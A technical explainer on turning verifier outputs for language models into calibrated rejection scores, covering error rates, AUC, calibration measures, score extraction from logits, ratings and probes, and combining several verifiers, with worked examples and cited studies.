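# Calibrated rejection scores from verifiers of language model output

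## What a score-reporting verifier does and what it leaves to the user

A verifier is a model, program or procedure that checks a language model's output. Builders add one because a language model's wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. The generator is the component that wrote the output, which may be a single language model or a larger system built on one. The downstream user is the person or program that receives the output and has to act on it. Examples of verifiers include a second language model that grades the first, a small trained classifier, and a count of how often the generator arrives at the same answer on repeated tries. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) groups such checks together as weak verification. Strong verification is the more resource-intensive judgment that a weak check tries to approximate, such as an expert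 reading the output line by line. Weak checks take fewer resources but make mistakes, so it makes sense for them to return a number instead of only yes or no.

A rejection score is a number that a verifier assigns to an output, with higher values meaning more reason to reject it. Many verifiers instead return the probability that the output is right, which can be subtracted from 1 to give a rejection score. Calibration means fitting scores to labelled data so that their values have a stated meaning. The raw score is the verifier's number before calibration.

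### Gate, selector, reporter

*E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method with a school problem that asks for Seth's age. Seth is twice as old as Brooke, and in two years their ages will add up to 28. The correct answer is 16. Suppose a generator answers 18 and a verifier gives that answer a rejection score of 0.7.

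A gate withholds the answer because its score exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, say 0.5, and the pupil gets an error message. A selector gets more answers from the generator. It might collect eight and return the one with the lowest rejection score, or keep drawing until one passes. If this works, the pupil gets 16 and never sees 18. A reporter returns 18 unchanged, along with its score of 0.7, and leaves the response to the pupil's app, which could show a warning, pass the problem to a teacher, or ignore the score.

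The same verifier can be used to discard outputs, choose among them, or report a score to the user. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) combines a verifier's probabilities that each sentence is correct into one score per machine-written report, using their minimum, mean or geometric mean. One experiment discards the lowest-scoring reports, such as the worst tenth. Another uses the scores to choose among 128 candidate reports for each study. A system could also use the same verifier to send a radiologist each report with its score.

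*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) describes a working reporter for rare-disease diagnosis. A language model reorders a shortlist of 30 candidate diseases. A verifier then compares the top candidate with databases of symptoms and biological pathways and attaches a verdict of confirm, flag or refute, without changing the ranking. Among 1,108 patients with a verdict, the top diagnosis was right in 51.4% of the confirmed cases and 12.1% of the refuted ones, so the verdict is clearly informative. But the top diagnosis was still right in roughly 17 of the 140 or so refuted cases. A gate would have withheld those diagnoses, whereas a clinician who sees them marked "refute" can order another test. Confirmed diagnoses also warrant some suspicion, because nearly half were wrong and the verdict comes from the same language model that did the ranking, though in a separate call.

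### A thousand answers, two hundred of them wrong

In an invented example, a generator answers 1,000 problems and gets 200 wrong, a base error rate of 20%. A verifier scores every answer, and at one threshold it flags 140 of the wrong answers and 40 of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Right answers | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

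Four rates follow, and they differ mostly in what they divide by:

- The false alarm rate is the share of right answers that the verifier flags: 40/800, or 5%.
- The miss rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes: 60/200, or 30%.
- Coverage is the share of all answers that a user accepts by following the flags: 820/1,000, or 82%.
- Selective error is the share of accepted answers that are wrong: 60/820, or 7.3%.

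Discarding the flagged answers cuts the error rate from 20% to 7.3%, but it removes 180 answers, 40 of which were correct. Kiyani and colleagues call accepting a wrong response a type-I error and rejecting a right one a type-II error, so their type-I rate corresponds to the miss rate here. One way to set a threshold like this one is to cap false alarms at 5%. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) does this, choosing each threshold to catch as much as possible on calibration data within that cap.

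Selective error is the rate most users care about, and it depends on the mix of answers as well as on the verifier. If 500 of the 1,000 answers had been wrong and the false alarm and miss rates had stayed at 5% and 30%, the verifier would have passed 150 wrong answers and 475 right ones, giving a selective error of 24%.

### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well a score ranks wrong outputs above right ones. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn wrong output has a higher score than a randomly drawn right one, with ties counting half. The flag in the example is a score with two values. A wrong answer outranks a right one when the verifier flags the wrong answer and passes the right one, which has probability 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. The two tie with probability 0.32. The AUC is therefore 0.665 + 0.32/2 = 0.825.

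When the stated meaning of a score S is the probability of error, calibration requires that

P(output is wrong | S = s) = s

for every value s that the score takes. Kiyani and colleagues give the mirror image of this condition, for a score that expresses confidence in correctness.

If all 1,000 answers get a score of 0.2, the score is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 20% of them are wrong, but it is useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. A threshold above 0.2 accepts every answer, with a selective error of 20%, and a threshold below 0.2 rejects every answer. The AUC is 0.5, the same as for a coin toss. Kiyani and colleagues make this point about any verifier that always returns the average rate. They call the missing quality sharpness, which is how often the scores fall near 0 or 1.

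A verifier's flag is more useful when it comes with a score. If each flagged answer gets 0.78, the fraction of flagged answers that are wrong (140/180), and each passed answer gets 0.07 (60/820), the scores are calibrated, up to rounding, with an AUC of 0.825. Scores of 0.99 and 0.90 would give the same AUC because the order is the same, but a user who read 0.90 as the probability of an error would throw out the 820 passed answers, 760 of which are right. Chen's pipeline also ranks answers well without giving its scores a stated meaning. Multiplying the ranking model's confidence by 1, 0.5 or 0.3, depending on the verdict, raised the AUC from 0.726 to 0.780, but it does not make the product a probability.

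To calibrate a verifier's scores, a designer needs a calibration set of labelled outputs that were kept out of the verifier's training. The designer uses these to work out what the score values mean. Applying that meaning to a new output usually relies on exchangeability, the condition that the joint distribution of the old and new cases does not depend on their order. Roughly, if the new case were shuffled in among the old ones, its content would give no clue to which one it was. Dhillon and colleagues assume this of their calibration and test data. If a verifier is calibrated on puzzles about ages and then deployed on olympiad geometry, the assumption fails without any visible sign in the scores.

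Probability of error is only one of the meanings that calibration can give a score:

- A probability of error of 0.05 means that 5% of the outputs with that score are wrong.
- A p-score comes from ranking an output against wrong outputs in the calibration set, and a wrong output gets a p-score at or below a tolerance fixed beforehand, say 0.05, with at most that probability.
- An e-score is the reciprocal of an e-value (a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the output is wrong), and its guarantee, a bound on the average ratio of errors to tolerance, still holds when the user picks the tolerance after seeing the score.

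Lower is better for each of these scores, which makes them easy to confuse. Accepting every answer with a p-score of at most 0.05 caps the miss rate at 5%, but the selective error still depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with, so a p-score of 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance of error.

### Why leave the output alone

Reporting a score lets users with different stakes choose their own thresholds without needing a new verifier. A publisher printing an answer key can't tolerate the 60 errors it would print at the threshold in the example, so it can lower the threshold and send more answers to an editor. A practice app for pupils can raise the threshold because a few wrong answers are acceptable there. A gate applies one threshold to both. It also discards the scores needed for another approach that Kiyani and colleagues study, which is to accept answers with low scores, reject those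 with high scores, and use strong verification only for those in between.

Reporting a score also leaves the generator's output distribution unchanged. A verifier that steers generation can distort that distribution even when it makes no mistakes. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, compare two ways of forcing valid output. Rejection sampling generates a complete string, checks it, and starts again if it fails. Tokenwise rejection sampling checks after every token (the small unit of text that a model emits at each step) and redraws the token until the verifier accepts the string so far. The verifier accepts an incomplete string if some continuation of it would be valid.

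Their example uses strings of zeros and ones, a generator that picks each digit by a fair coin toss, and a rule that a valid string contains at least one zero. Of the eight strings of length three, only 111 breaks the rule. Rejection sampling discards 111 whenever it appears, so each of the seven valid strings comes out with probability 1/7. When the verifier checks each token instead, it accepts any first two digits, since a zero can still follow. After 11 it rejects another 1, and the sampler must write 0. The generator opens with 11 a quarter of the time, so 110 comes out with probability 1/4 and each of the other six valid strings with probability 1/8. For strings of length D, the string whose only zero is its last digit gets probability 1/2^(D−1) and every other valid string gets 1/2^D. That one string receives all the probability of the invalid string, which should have been shared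 equally among the valid strings.

Speed is the reason to accept this. Botta and colleagues also consider a task where the only valid string is D zeros. Rejection sampling needs D × 2^D calls to the generator on average, while tokenwise rejection sampling with a perfect verifier needs 2D. For D = 10, that is 10,240 calls compared with 20.

When an imperfect verifier guides generation, the distortion can build up over a long output. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the letters a and b are equally good at every step, but the verifier overrates any string ending in a by a small factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, each a gets probability 1.1/2.1, about 0.524, instead of 0.5. The difference is too small to notice in one letter, but over 400 letters it adds nearly ten extra a's on average, almost a full standard deviation. The distance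 between the actual and the intended distribution grows at least in proportion to ε√H, where H is the output length, until it reaches a constant size. This damage comes from a particular way of using the verifier during generation and is partly avoidable. Rohatgi and colleagues propose a sampler that sometimes erases its latest step and goes back, and they prove that it avoids the build-up for a broad class of verifier errors.

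Botta and colleagues note that for a proof or a working program, people often want only one good output, so the relative weights hardly matter. The weights matter when someone treats the outputs as a sample, for example to get varied test cases or to estimate how often a generator gives a certain answer. A score-reporting verifier preserves the distribution only until the user receives the outputs. Discarding every flagged answer has the same effect as a gate, and if the 40 false alarms are mostly right answers reached by unusual methods, those methods will go missing.

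### When nobody acts on the score, or the wrong person does

If users ignore the scores, the 1,000 answers reach them with all 200 errors, exactly as they would with no verifier. OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text and images in 13 categories of harmful content, is a large deployed example of a score-reporting verifier. Developers can request the scores together with a generated response. According to OpenAI's guide, "The model still generates normally", and the developer should review the results before showing the output to anyone. When an application streams the response, the scores arrive only after the full output exists, so any text the application displays as it streams appears before the scores do. In a developer forum thread, *New feature*, one participant objected that the option adds a score to the response but does not keep a harmful input from running. A reply confirmed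 this and recommended screening inputs first with the standalone moderation endpoint.

The decision may also fall to someone who knows less than the verifier's maker. In another thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer describes an image that the service flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. The developer asks whether the app should allow everything below 0.5, and whether 0.5 for sexual content means pornography or a short skirt. Another participant answered that OpenAI does not publish the thresholds behind its flags and that they are not 0.5. Sample code in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* nevertheless blocks anything with a violence score above 0.5, as well as whatever OpenAI flags. If OpenAI already flags violence at 0.35, the extra rule is probably redundant. Mozilla.ai's guardrail library, according to its page *openai moderation*, takes the highest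 category score as the risk of the whole output. Even if every category score were a true probability, the highest would be only a lower bound on the chance that the content falls into at least one category.

OpenAI has changed its account of what the scores mean. Older documentation, reproduced in a DeepLearning.AI forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warns that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announces that a new model's scores "more accurately represent the probability" of a policy violation. The version for developers, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, adds that thresholds set on one model should work very similarly on later ones. OpenAI's guide, however, defines a category score as the model's confidence that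 the input contains content in the category, and cautions that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as OpenAI upgrades the model.

The published evaluation doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. This area measures discrimination, meaning how well the scores rank content that belongs in a category above content that doesn't. Squaring every score would leave the area unchanged but destroy any calibration.

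The sample response in OpenAI's developer announcement gives some reason to doubt that the scores are calibrated. For the input "I want to kill them!", it shows 0.63 for threatening harassment and 0.30 for harassment. OpenAI defines threatening harassment as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, so it cannot be more probable than harassment. The figures may be only illustrative, and two scores can each be calibrated across many inputs yet be inconsistent on a single one. But a developer who wants to know what 0.35 means for their own images will have to label some of them and count how many of those scoring near 0.35 belong to the category.

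## Defining the error, collecting labels and obtaining a raw score

A probability of error means nothing until someone has decided what counts as an error. Suppose the pupil's app asks for Seth's age with full working and a last line that contains only a number. The generator returns five steps:

1. Let Brooke be B years old, so Seth is 2B.
2. In two years their ages will add up to 28, so B + 2B + 2 = 28.
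3. Therefore 3B = 24 and B = 8.
4. Seth, Brooke's older brother, is twice that age.
5. Seth is 16 years old.

The answer is right, but only by luck. Step 2 adds two years for one person instead of two, and step 3 subtracts 4 where step 2 called for 2, so the slips cancel. Nothing in the problem makes Seth and Brooke siblings, and the last line is a sentence instead of a number. Whether this response contains an error depends on the event, and so does the meaning of a calibrated score of 0.1:

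| Event | Does it occur here? | What a score of 0.1 means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong final answer | No | 10% of responses with this score end in a wrong answer |
| First wrong step | Yes, at step 2 | 10% of steps with this score are wrong, given that every earlier step is right |
| Unsupported claim | Yes, at step 4 | 10% of responses with this score state something the problem does not support |
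| Broken requirement | Yes, at step 5 | 10% of responses with this score break an instruction |

If the error is defined as a wrong final answer, a score of 0.1 is reasonable here, and it is enough for an app that shows only the answer. But a teacher who reads the same 0.1 as a score for errors in the working will accept two bad steps.

When the error is an unsupported claim, the designer also has to say which evidence counts. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) audited the notes that long-running agents (language models that carry out tasks over many steps) save for later use. They broke each note into parts and called it supported only if the evidence supported every part. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, of the job, and of the job being the reason. They judged 400 notes twice, first using only the passages each note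 cited, then adding up to 12 passages retrieved from earlier in the history. Of the notes that were unsupported by the cited passages alone, about 60% were supported once the retrieved passages were added.

The verifier should therefore be given the same evidence as the labeller. Among notes that were supported only when the wider history was considered, a verifier built on the Gemma model accepted 58.0% when given only the citations and 95.5% when given the wider history. More evidence did not stop verifiers from accepting unsupported notes. They accepted 59–89% of these, depending on the model and set-up.

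### Labels and their noise

A program can label final answers by comparing them with a reference, but labeling steps and claims usually requires a person or another model. Liu and Zhao collected two independent model assessments of each part of a note and sent disagreements to a blinded adjudicator, which left 391 of the 400 notes with a usable label. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* relies on a single model, RadNLI, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. A machine-written sentence is labeled right if it follows from some sentence in the radiologist's report. RadNLI is 80% accurate on its test set, and the rule is also biased, because it labels a true finding as wrong if the radiologist didn't mention it.

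Calibration copies such mistakes into the score. Suppose the labeller marks a fraction a of right outputs as wrong and a fraction b of wrong outputs as right, whatever else is true of the output. An output whose real probability of error is p then gets the label "wrong" with probability

a + (1 − a − b)p.

A score calibrated on these labels estimates that quantity instead of p. With a = b = 0.2, an output that is certainly right gets 0.2 and one that is certainly wrong gets 0.8. The ranking of outputs stays the same because the formula rises with p, but a calibration check against the same labels won't detect the distortion. If the only mistakes are correct outputs labelled "wrong", so that a = 0.2 and b = 0, the score is 0.2 + 0.8p, which is too high for every output that isn't certainly wrong. A designer can have experts relabel a sample, estimate a and b, and solve for p, but this works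 only if the mistakes are spread evenly across outputs. Labellers probably make more mistakes on hard outputs, and in that case the ranking can be less accurate too.

The proportion of wrong outputs in the data also affects what a score means. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) trains one type of verifier on a balanced mixture of right and wrong solutions. The radiology study dropped right sentences until about half of the remainder were wrong. Balancing the data can help training, but a score of 0.5 then means an even chance of error in a population where half the outputs are wrong. If only 20% are wrong in use and nothing else differs, the odds of error at that score drop from 1 to 0.25, a probability of 0.2. The calibration set should therefore have the same proportion of wrong outputs as users will encounter.

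Many datasets contain several answers to each problem, and all the answers to a given problem should go into the same set, either training or calibration. If seven answers to Seth's problem go into the training set and the eighth into the calibration set, the verifier may simply have learned that 16 is correct. It will then perform better on the eighth answer than it would on a new problem.

Even when all eight responses to a prompt are in the calibration set, they are not eight independent cases. A generator may get an easy problem right all eight times, or misread a problem and get it wrong all eight times. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) finds that a single verifier's errors are dependent within a group of responses to the same prompt. The paper suggests that groups tend to be entirely right or entirely wrong, and it can't separate shared verifier mistakes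 from differences in prompt difficulty. Which of the two causes the dependence makes little difference for calibration.

By a standard approximation, n answers are equivalent to n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where m is the number of answers per problem and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same problem. For example, 1,000 answers, eight to each of 125 problems, are equivalent to about 222 independent answers if ρ = 0.5. Drawing one answer at random from each problem gives 125 cases that can be exchangeable with a single answer to a new problem.

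### Reading a score from the verdict

The simplest raw score comes from asking a language model whether an answer is correct and reading the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Zhang and colleagues use P(Yes), so the rejection score would be 1 − P(Yes). The log-odds put the same information on a wider scale:

L = log P(No) − log P(Yes).

A language model computes a number called a logit for every token, then exponentiates the logits and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get probabilities. That sum cancels in L, so L is the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes".

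The difference in scale matters when a score saturates near 0 or 1. Suppose two answers have L = 8 and L = 12, and that almost all the probability goes to "Yes" and "No". P(No) is then 0.9997 for one and 0.999994 for the other. Both round to 1.00 at two decimals, and to exactly 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Once the scores are tied, every threshold accepts both answers or rejects both, and no later calibration can separate them. The log-odds are still 8 and 12. In exact arithmetic the two scales rank answers identically, so log-odds help only if the designer computes L from the logits before any rounding.

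TOPReward uses the probability of "True" to track a robot's progress through a task. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this score tends to saturate at 1.0 almost immediately, which leaves no room to show that a run is going wrong. TOPReward's rank correlation with the actual order of the steps was 0.565, compared with 0.966 for a score that used the whole range of a rating scale and was averaged over five repeats.

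Better resolution does not help when the verifier has missed the mistake. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 and two other services, which cost $10 each before a 20% bundling discount. The generator charges him for only one of the two bundled services and concludes that he saves $42, when the right answer is $34. A discriminative verifier gave this answer a 0.999 probability of being right. Such a verifier is a language model trained as a classifier, and it computes the probability from a single logit z as 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

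Their generative verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The designer samples K separate pieces of reasoning, usually 32, reads P(Yes) after each, and averages the values. For Tim's problem the average was 0.0015. Most of the benefit seems to come from the written reasoning, since the same kind of verifier without it did about as well as a discriminative one, or slightly better. Written reasoning can also bring ties back, because if P(Yes) is very close to 0 or 1 after each piece, an average of 32 moves in steps of roughly 1/32.

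### Reading a score from a rating scale

A designer can ask for a rating instead of a yes or no. Most language model judges report the single most probable rating. Kwok and colleagues instead take the expected value over all of the score tokens, then average over repeats and criteria:

R(x, τ) = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) φ(v_g).

Here x is the task and τ is the trajectory, the record of what an agent did. The sums run over C criteria, K repeated evaluations and G score tokens, and φ(v_g) is the numerical value of token v_g. The usual scale has 20 levels, each written as a letter so that the designer can read its probability.

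Suppose a verifier rates two outputs on a scale from 1 to 5. For the first, it puts probability 0.6 on a rating of 5 and 0.4 on a rating of 4. For the second, it puts 0.9 on a 5 and 0.1 on a 4. A judge that reports only the most likely rating would give both outputs a 5, but their expected ratings are 4.6 and 4.9. Rescaling these to run from 0 to 1 and subtracting the results from 1 gives rejection scores of 0.10 and 0.025.

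On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line, an ordinary judge gave the same rating to both trajectories in 26.7% of comparisons. Averaging 16 evaluations cut the ties to 5.5%, and the expected value produced none. Kwok and colleagues also ran one pair of database queries through the verifier 100 times, with these results:

| Score | Correct one higher | Tie | Correct one lower |
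| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable of 5 ratings | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected value, 5 ratings | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected value, 20 ratings | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The expected value broke the ties, but many of them incorrectly. Breaking the 88 ties at random would have brought the ordinary judge to 56 correct rankings on average, so only the increase from 56 to 69 or 77 can be credited to the expected value.

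When a provider hides token probabilities, the designer can still ask the model to state its confidence as a number and use that as the raw score. Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 state scores from 1 to 10, which ranked the correct trajectory strictly higher in 74.9% of comparisons and tied in 10.9%. They then passed GPT-5.5's written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose token probabilities they could read, and got 80.1% with no ties. If a tie counts as half, as it does in the AUC, the stated scores also come to about 80%. In this test, reading the probabilities broke ties but did not otherwise improve the ranking.

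These results call for caution when used for a rejection score, for two reasons. First, the prompt shows the verifier two trajectories side by side, so the score for one may depend on the other, whereas a reporter usually has a single output to score. Second, Kwok and colleagues support their claim that finer scales are better calibrated with a signal-to-noise ratio that rises from 0.775 to 0.799. That ratio measures how far apart right and wrong trajectories score, which is discrimination rather than calibration.

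### Reading a score from internal states

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, so the model doesn't have to state a verdict. ReXTrust, one of the baselines in the radiology study, uses activations from the 16th layer of MAIRA-2, the model that wrote the reports. Its AUC was 0.819 on MAIRA-2's sentences but fell to 0.411, worse than chance, on reports from a different generator, CheXagent-8B, where it labelled every sentence as correct. A probe fitted to one generator's activations may therefore need refitting whenever the generator changes.

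Some methods of this kind need no training. *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* describes Clue, which judges a solution by comparing its path through the model's internal states with the paths of earlier successes and failures. Clue still needs past solutions with reliable labels.

### From step scores to one score

A process reward model scores each step of a response. If p_i is the probability that step i is right given that all earlier steps are right, then the probability that the whole response is free of wrong steps is

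p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n.

This is the chain rule of probability, which doesn't require the steps to be independent. For five steps at 0.95 each, the product is 0.77, so the rejection score is 0.23. Using the minimum or the mean, both 0.95, would give a score of 0.05. The gap widens with more steps. For twenty steps at 0.95 each, the product is 0.36, so the rejection score is 0.64.

If one of the five steps drops to 0.50, the product is 0.41, the minimum is 0.50 and the mean is 0.86. The minimum identifies the weakest step, but it can overestimate the chance that every step is right and never underestimates it. When each p_i is the unconditional probability that a step is right, the mean is the expected share of right steps. The mean can stay high even when a long response contains a fatal error.

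The product is the right formula when the error is defined as "any step is wrong", but small errors in the step scores compound. If each of five steps has a 0.97 probability of being right and the verifier scores each at 0.95, the product is 0.77 instead of 0.86. Liu and Zhao found a related effect when they made a verifier check two or four additional statements known to be true. The extra checks could make the verifier reject more valid notes, even though the notes and the evidence hadn't changed. The product also doesn't give the probability of a wrong final answer, because slips can cancel, as they do in Seth's problem.

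The radiology study tests several of these rules on real output. Its verifiers are versions of the Qwen2.5 language model with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 203,000 sentences that MAIRA-2 wrote. After each sentence, the verifier assigns a probability to the label 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), based on the patient's clinical details and the report so far. The AUC was 0.834 for the smaller model and 0.841 for the larger. On CheXagent-8B's reports, where the probe failed, the AUCs were 0.729 and 0.754.

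The study used F1-CheXbert to score the reports that remained after rejection. This metric compares the findings in a machine-written report with those in the radiologist's report. The score before any rejection was 0.329.

| Reports discarded | Verifier, mean | Verifier, geometric mean | Verifier, minimum | Probe, mean | Generator's entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.344 | 0.342 | 0.340 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
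| 20% | 0.358 | 0.356 | 0.343 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Entropy here is the generator's uncertainty about its tokens. On the first measure, rejecting the reports with the highest entropy made the remaining reports worse. On the second, F1-RadGraph, entropy did slightly better than any of the verifier's scores at 20%, although all the gains there were tiny.

The mean sentence score beat the minimum throughout, but that may be due to the metric. F1-CheXbert gives partial credit for a report that gets most findings right, which is close to what a mean of sentence scores measures. A hospital that wanted to catch every report containing a dangerous sentence would need to test for that directly. The verifier receives only the text and clinical details, not the X-ray, so it may have partly learned which sentences tend to be true, such as "No pneumothorax". The study leaves calibration of the verifier's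 probabilities to future work.

### Combining several verifiers

Averaging several verifiers gives a poor one the same weight as a good one. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) found that weights learned from a fully labelled dataset beat a plain average by up to 11.2 percentage points. When they learned the weights from only 1% of the labels, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. Their system, Weaver, needs few labels because it estimates each verifier's accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree.

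Weaver turns every score into a vote of right or wrong and drops verifiers that look uninformative. It uses the labelled 1% to estimate how often the generator is right. It then fits the verifiers' accuracies to the observed votes, assuming that the verifiers' mistakes are independent given the true label.

A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose half of all answers are right, and each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. For verifiers with accuracies a_1 and a_2,

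2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a_1 − 1)(2a_2 − 1).

Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (2a_1 − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Without labels for individual answers, this gives a_1 = 0.9, and the same calculation gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two accuracies.

Bayes' rule then combines the votes. If verifier 1 votes "wrong" and the other two vote "right", the odds that the answer is right are (0.1/0.9) × (0.8/0.2) × (0.7/0.3), or about 1.04, which is a probability of 0.51. The two weaker verifiers therefore only just outweigh the strong one.

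Saad-Falcon and colleagues used Weaver, which weights and combines verifiers' scores, with 33 verifiers to pick one of 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave to each question. Across four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, Weaver's pick was right 87.7% of the time on average. Taking the most common answer scored 72.2%, a plain average of ten leading reward models (models trained to score responses) scored 69.1%, and a perfect verifier would have scored 91.9%. The comparison with the plain average overstates the benefit of weighting, because Weaver also used more verifiers. When both methods used the same verifiers, Weaver led by 2.4 to 10.1 percentage points. These results don't show that Weaver's probabilities are calibrated, because selecting an answer depends only on the order of the scores.

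### Why more verifiers soon stop helping

The gains shrank as Saad-Falcon and colleagues added verifiers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard examples. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten judges at 3.51 independent ones, which corresponds to φ of about 0.21. At that correlation, no number of additional judges would get the panel past five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a panel worth about 2.2 votes that fails to do meaningfully better than its best single member.

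Choosing different models reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* finds that model family, prompt style and training seed do not simply explain these errors. Language models also share errors when they answer questions themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905.

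Repeating one verifier has a similar limit, because averaging reduces random variation but not consistent bias. When Kwok and colleagues increased the number of evaluations from 1 to 16, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.5%. Scoring different criteria may be a better use of the budget. They scored trajectories separately on whether the agent met the specification, produced the right output and avoided errors. Each criterion alone gave an accuracy between 75.2% and 76.4%, and averaging the three gave 78.3%.

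Correlated errors distort a reported score more than a ranking. Suppose three identical copies of a verifier that is right 80% of the time all accept an answer, on a task where half the answers are right. Bayes' rule with the independence assumption gives odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a probability of 0.98, but the true probability is still 0.80. Estimating the verifiers' accuracy from their agreement makes this worse, because the copies always agree and so each is estimated to be perfect. The combined score therefore needs its own calibration on labelled outputs, even if each verifier was already calibrated. E-values are an exception, because the average of valid e-values is valid however strongly the verifiers' errors are correlated.

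## Converting a raw score into a probability of error

To turn a raw score into a probability of error, a designer measures how often outputs with that score are wrong and reports that fraction instead. Let R be the reported score, and let W be 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. The calibration condition from earlier is then P(W = 1 | R = r) = r.

A finite calibration set gives only an estimate of the left-hand side, so in practice nobody hits this target exactly. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, use an approximate version. They call a score (ε, α)-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − α,

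|P(W = 1 | R) − R| ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a new output has at least a 90% chance of getting a score within 0.05 of the true error rate for that score.

Gupta and colleagues also prove that a score is perfectly calibrated exactly when it comes from sorting outputs into groups by some rule and giving each output its group's true error rate. With a single group, every output gets the base error rate. Finer groups separate risky outputs from safe ones but leave fewer labels for estimating each group's rate.

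### Measuring how far off a score is

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and what happened:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (r_i − w_i)².

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the N outputs into bins by score. In each bin it compares the mean score r̄_b with the fraction that are wrong, w̄_b, and it weights the gap by the number of outputs n_b:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |r̄_b − w̄_b|.

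Zero is the best value for both. Here they are for the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 200 wrong, scored in three ways:

| Score given | ECE | Brier | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 to every answer | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| 0.78 if flagged, 0.07 if passed | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.825 |
| 0.99 if flagged, 0.90 if passed | 0.716 | 0.655 | 0.825 |

ECE doesn't measure discrimination, so the constant score gets a perfect result. The Brier score does penalise the constant score, because it also depends on discrimination. If π(r) is the true error rate among outputs scored r, the expected Brier score is the average of (r − π(r))² plus the average of π(r)(1 − π(r)). The first term measures miscalibration. The second is the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration, and it shrinks as the score gets better at separating right outputs from wrong ones. For the last row the two terms are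 0.569 and 0.087, so recalibration could remove most of the loss, which a designer couldn't tell from the total of 0.655 alone.

The Brier score also depends on the base error rate. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a verifier that assigns 0.02 to every output has a Brier score of 0.0196, which looks excellent. A verifier's Brier score can usefully be compared with p(1 − p), the Brier score from assigning the base error rate p to every output.

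ECE and the Brier score can rank methods differently. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of training a model to state its confidence. On mathematics, the DCPO method had a lower ECE than RLCR (0.122 against 0.145) but a slightly higher Brier score (0.147 against 0.144). RLCR's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

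Opposite errors within a bin can cancel in the ECE. Suppose a bin holds 100 outputs scored 0.02 and 100 scored 0.18, and 10 outputs in each group are wrong. The mean score and the error rate are both 0.10, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though every score in it is off by 0.08. Small bins, in contrast, inflate the ECE. In a bin of 20 outputs with a true error rate of 0.2, the observed rate differs from the true rate by about 0.07 on average through chance alone, so even a perfectly calibrated score will have an ECE well above zero.

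A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the fraction of outputs that are wrong on the vertical. Calibrated bins lie near the diagonal, and a point above it means that the rejection score understates the risk. Unlike a single number, the diagram shows which scores are miscalibrated. But a point based on five outputs looks the same as one based on 500 unless the diagram includes counts or uncertainty intervals.

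### Correcting the score bin by bin

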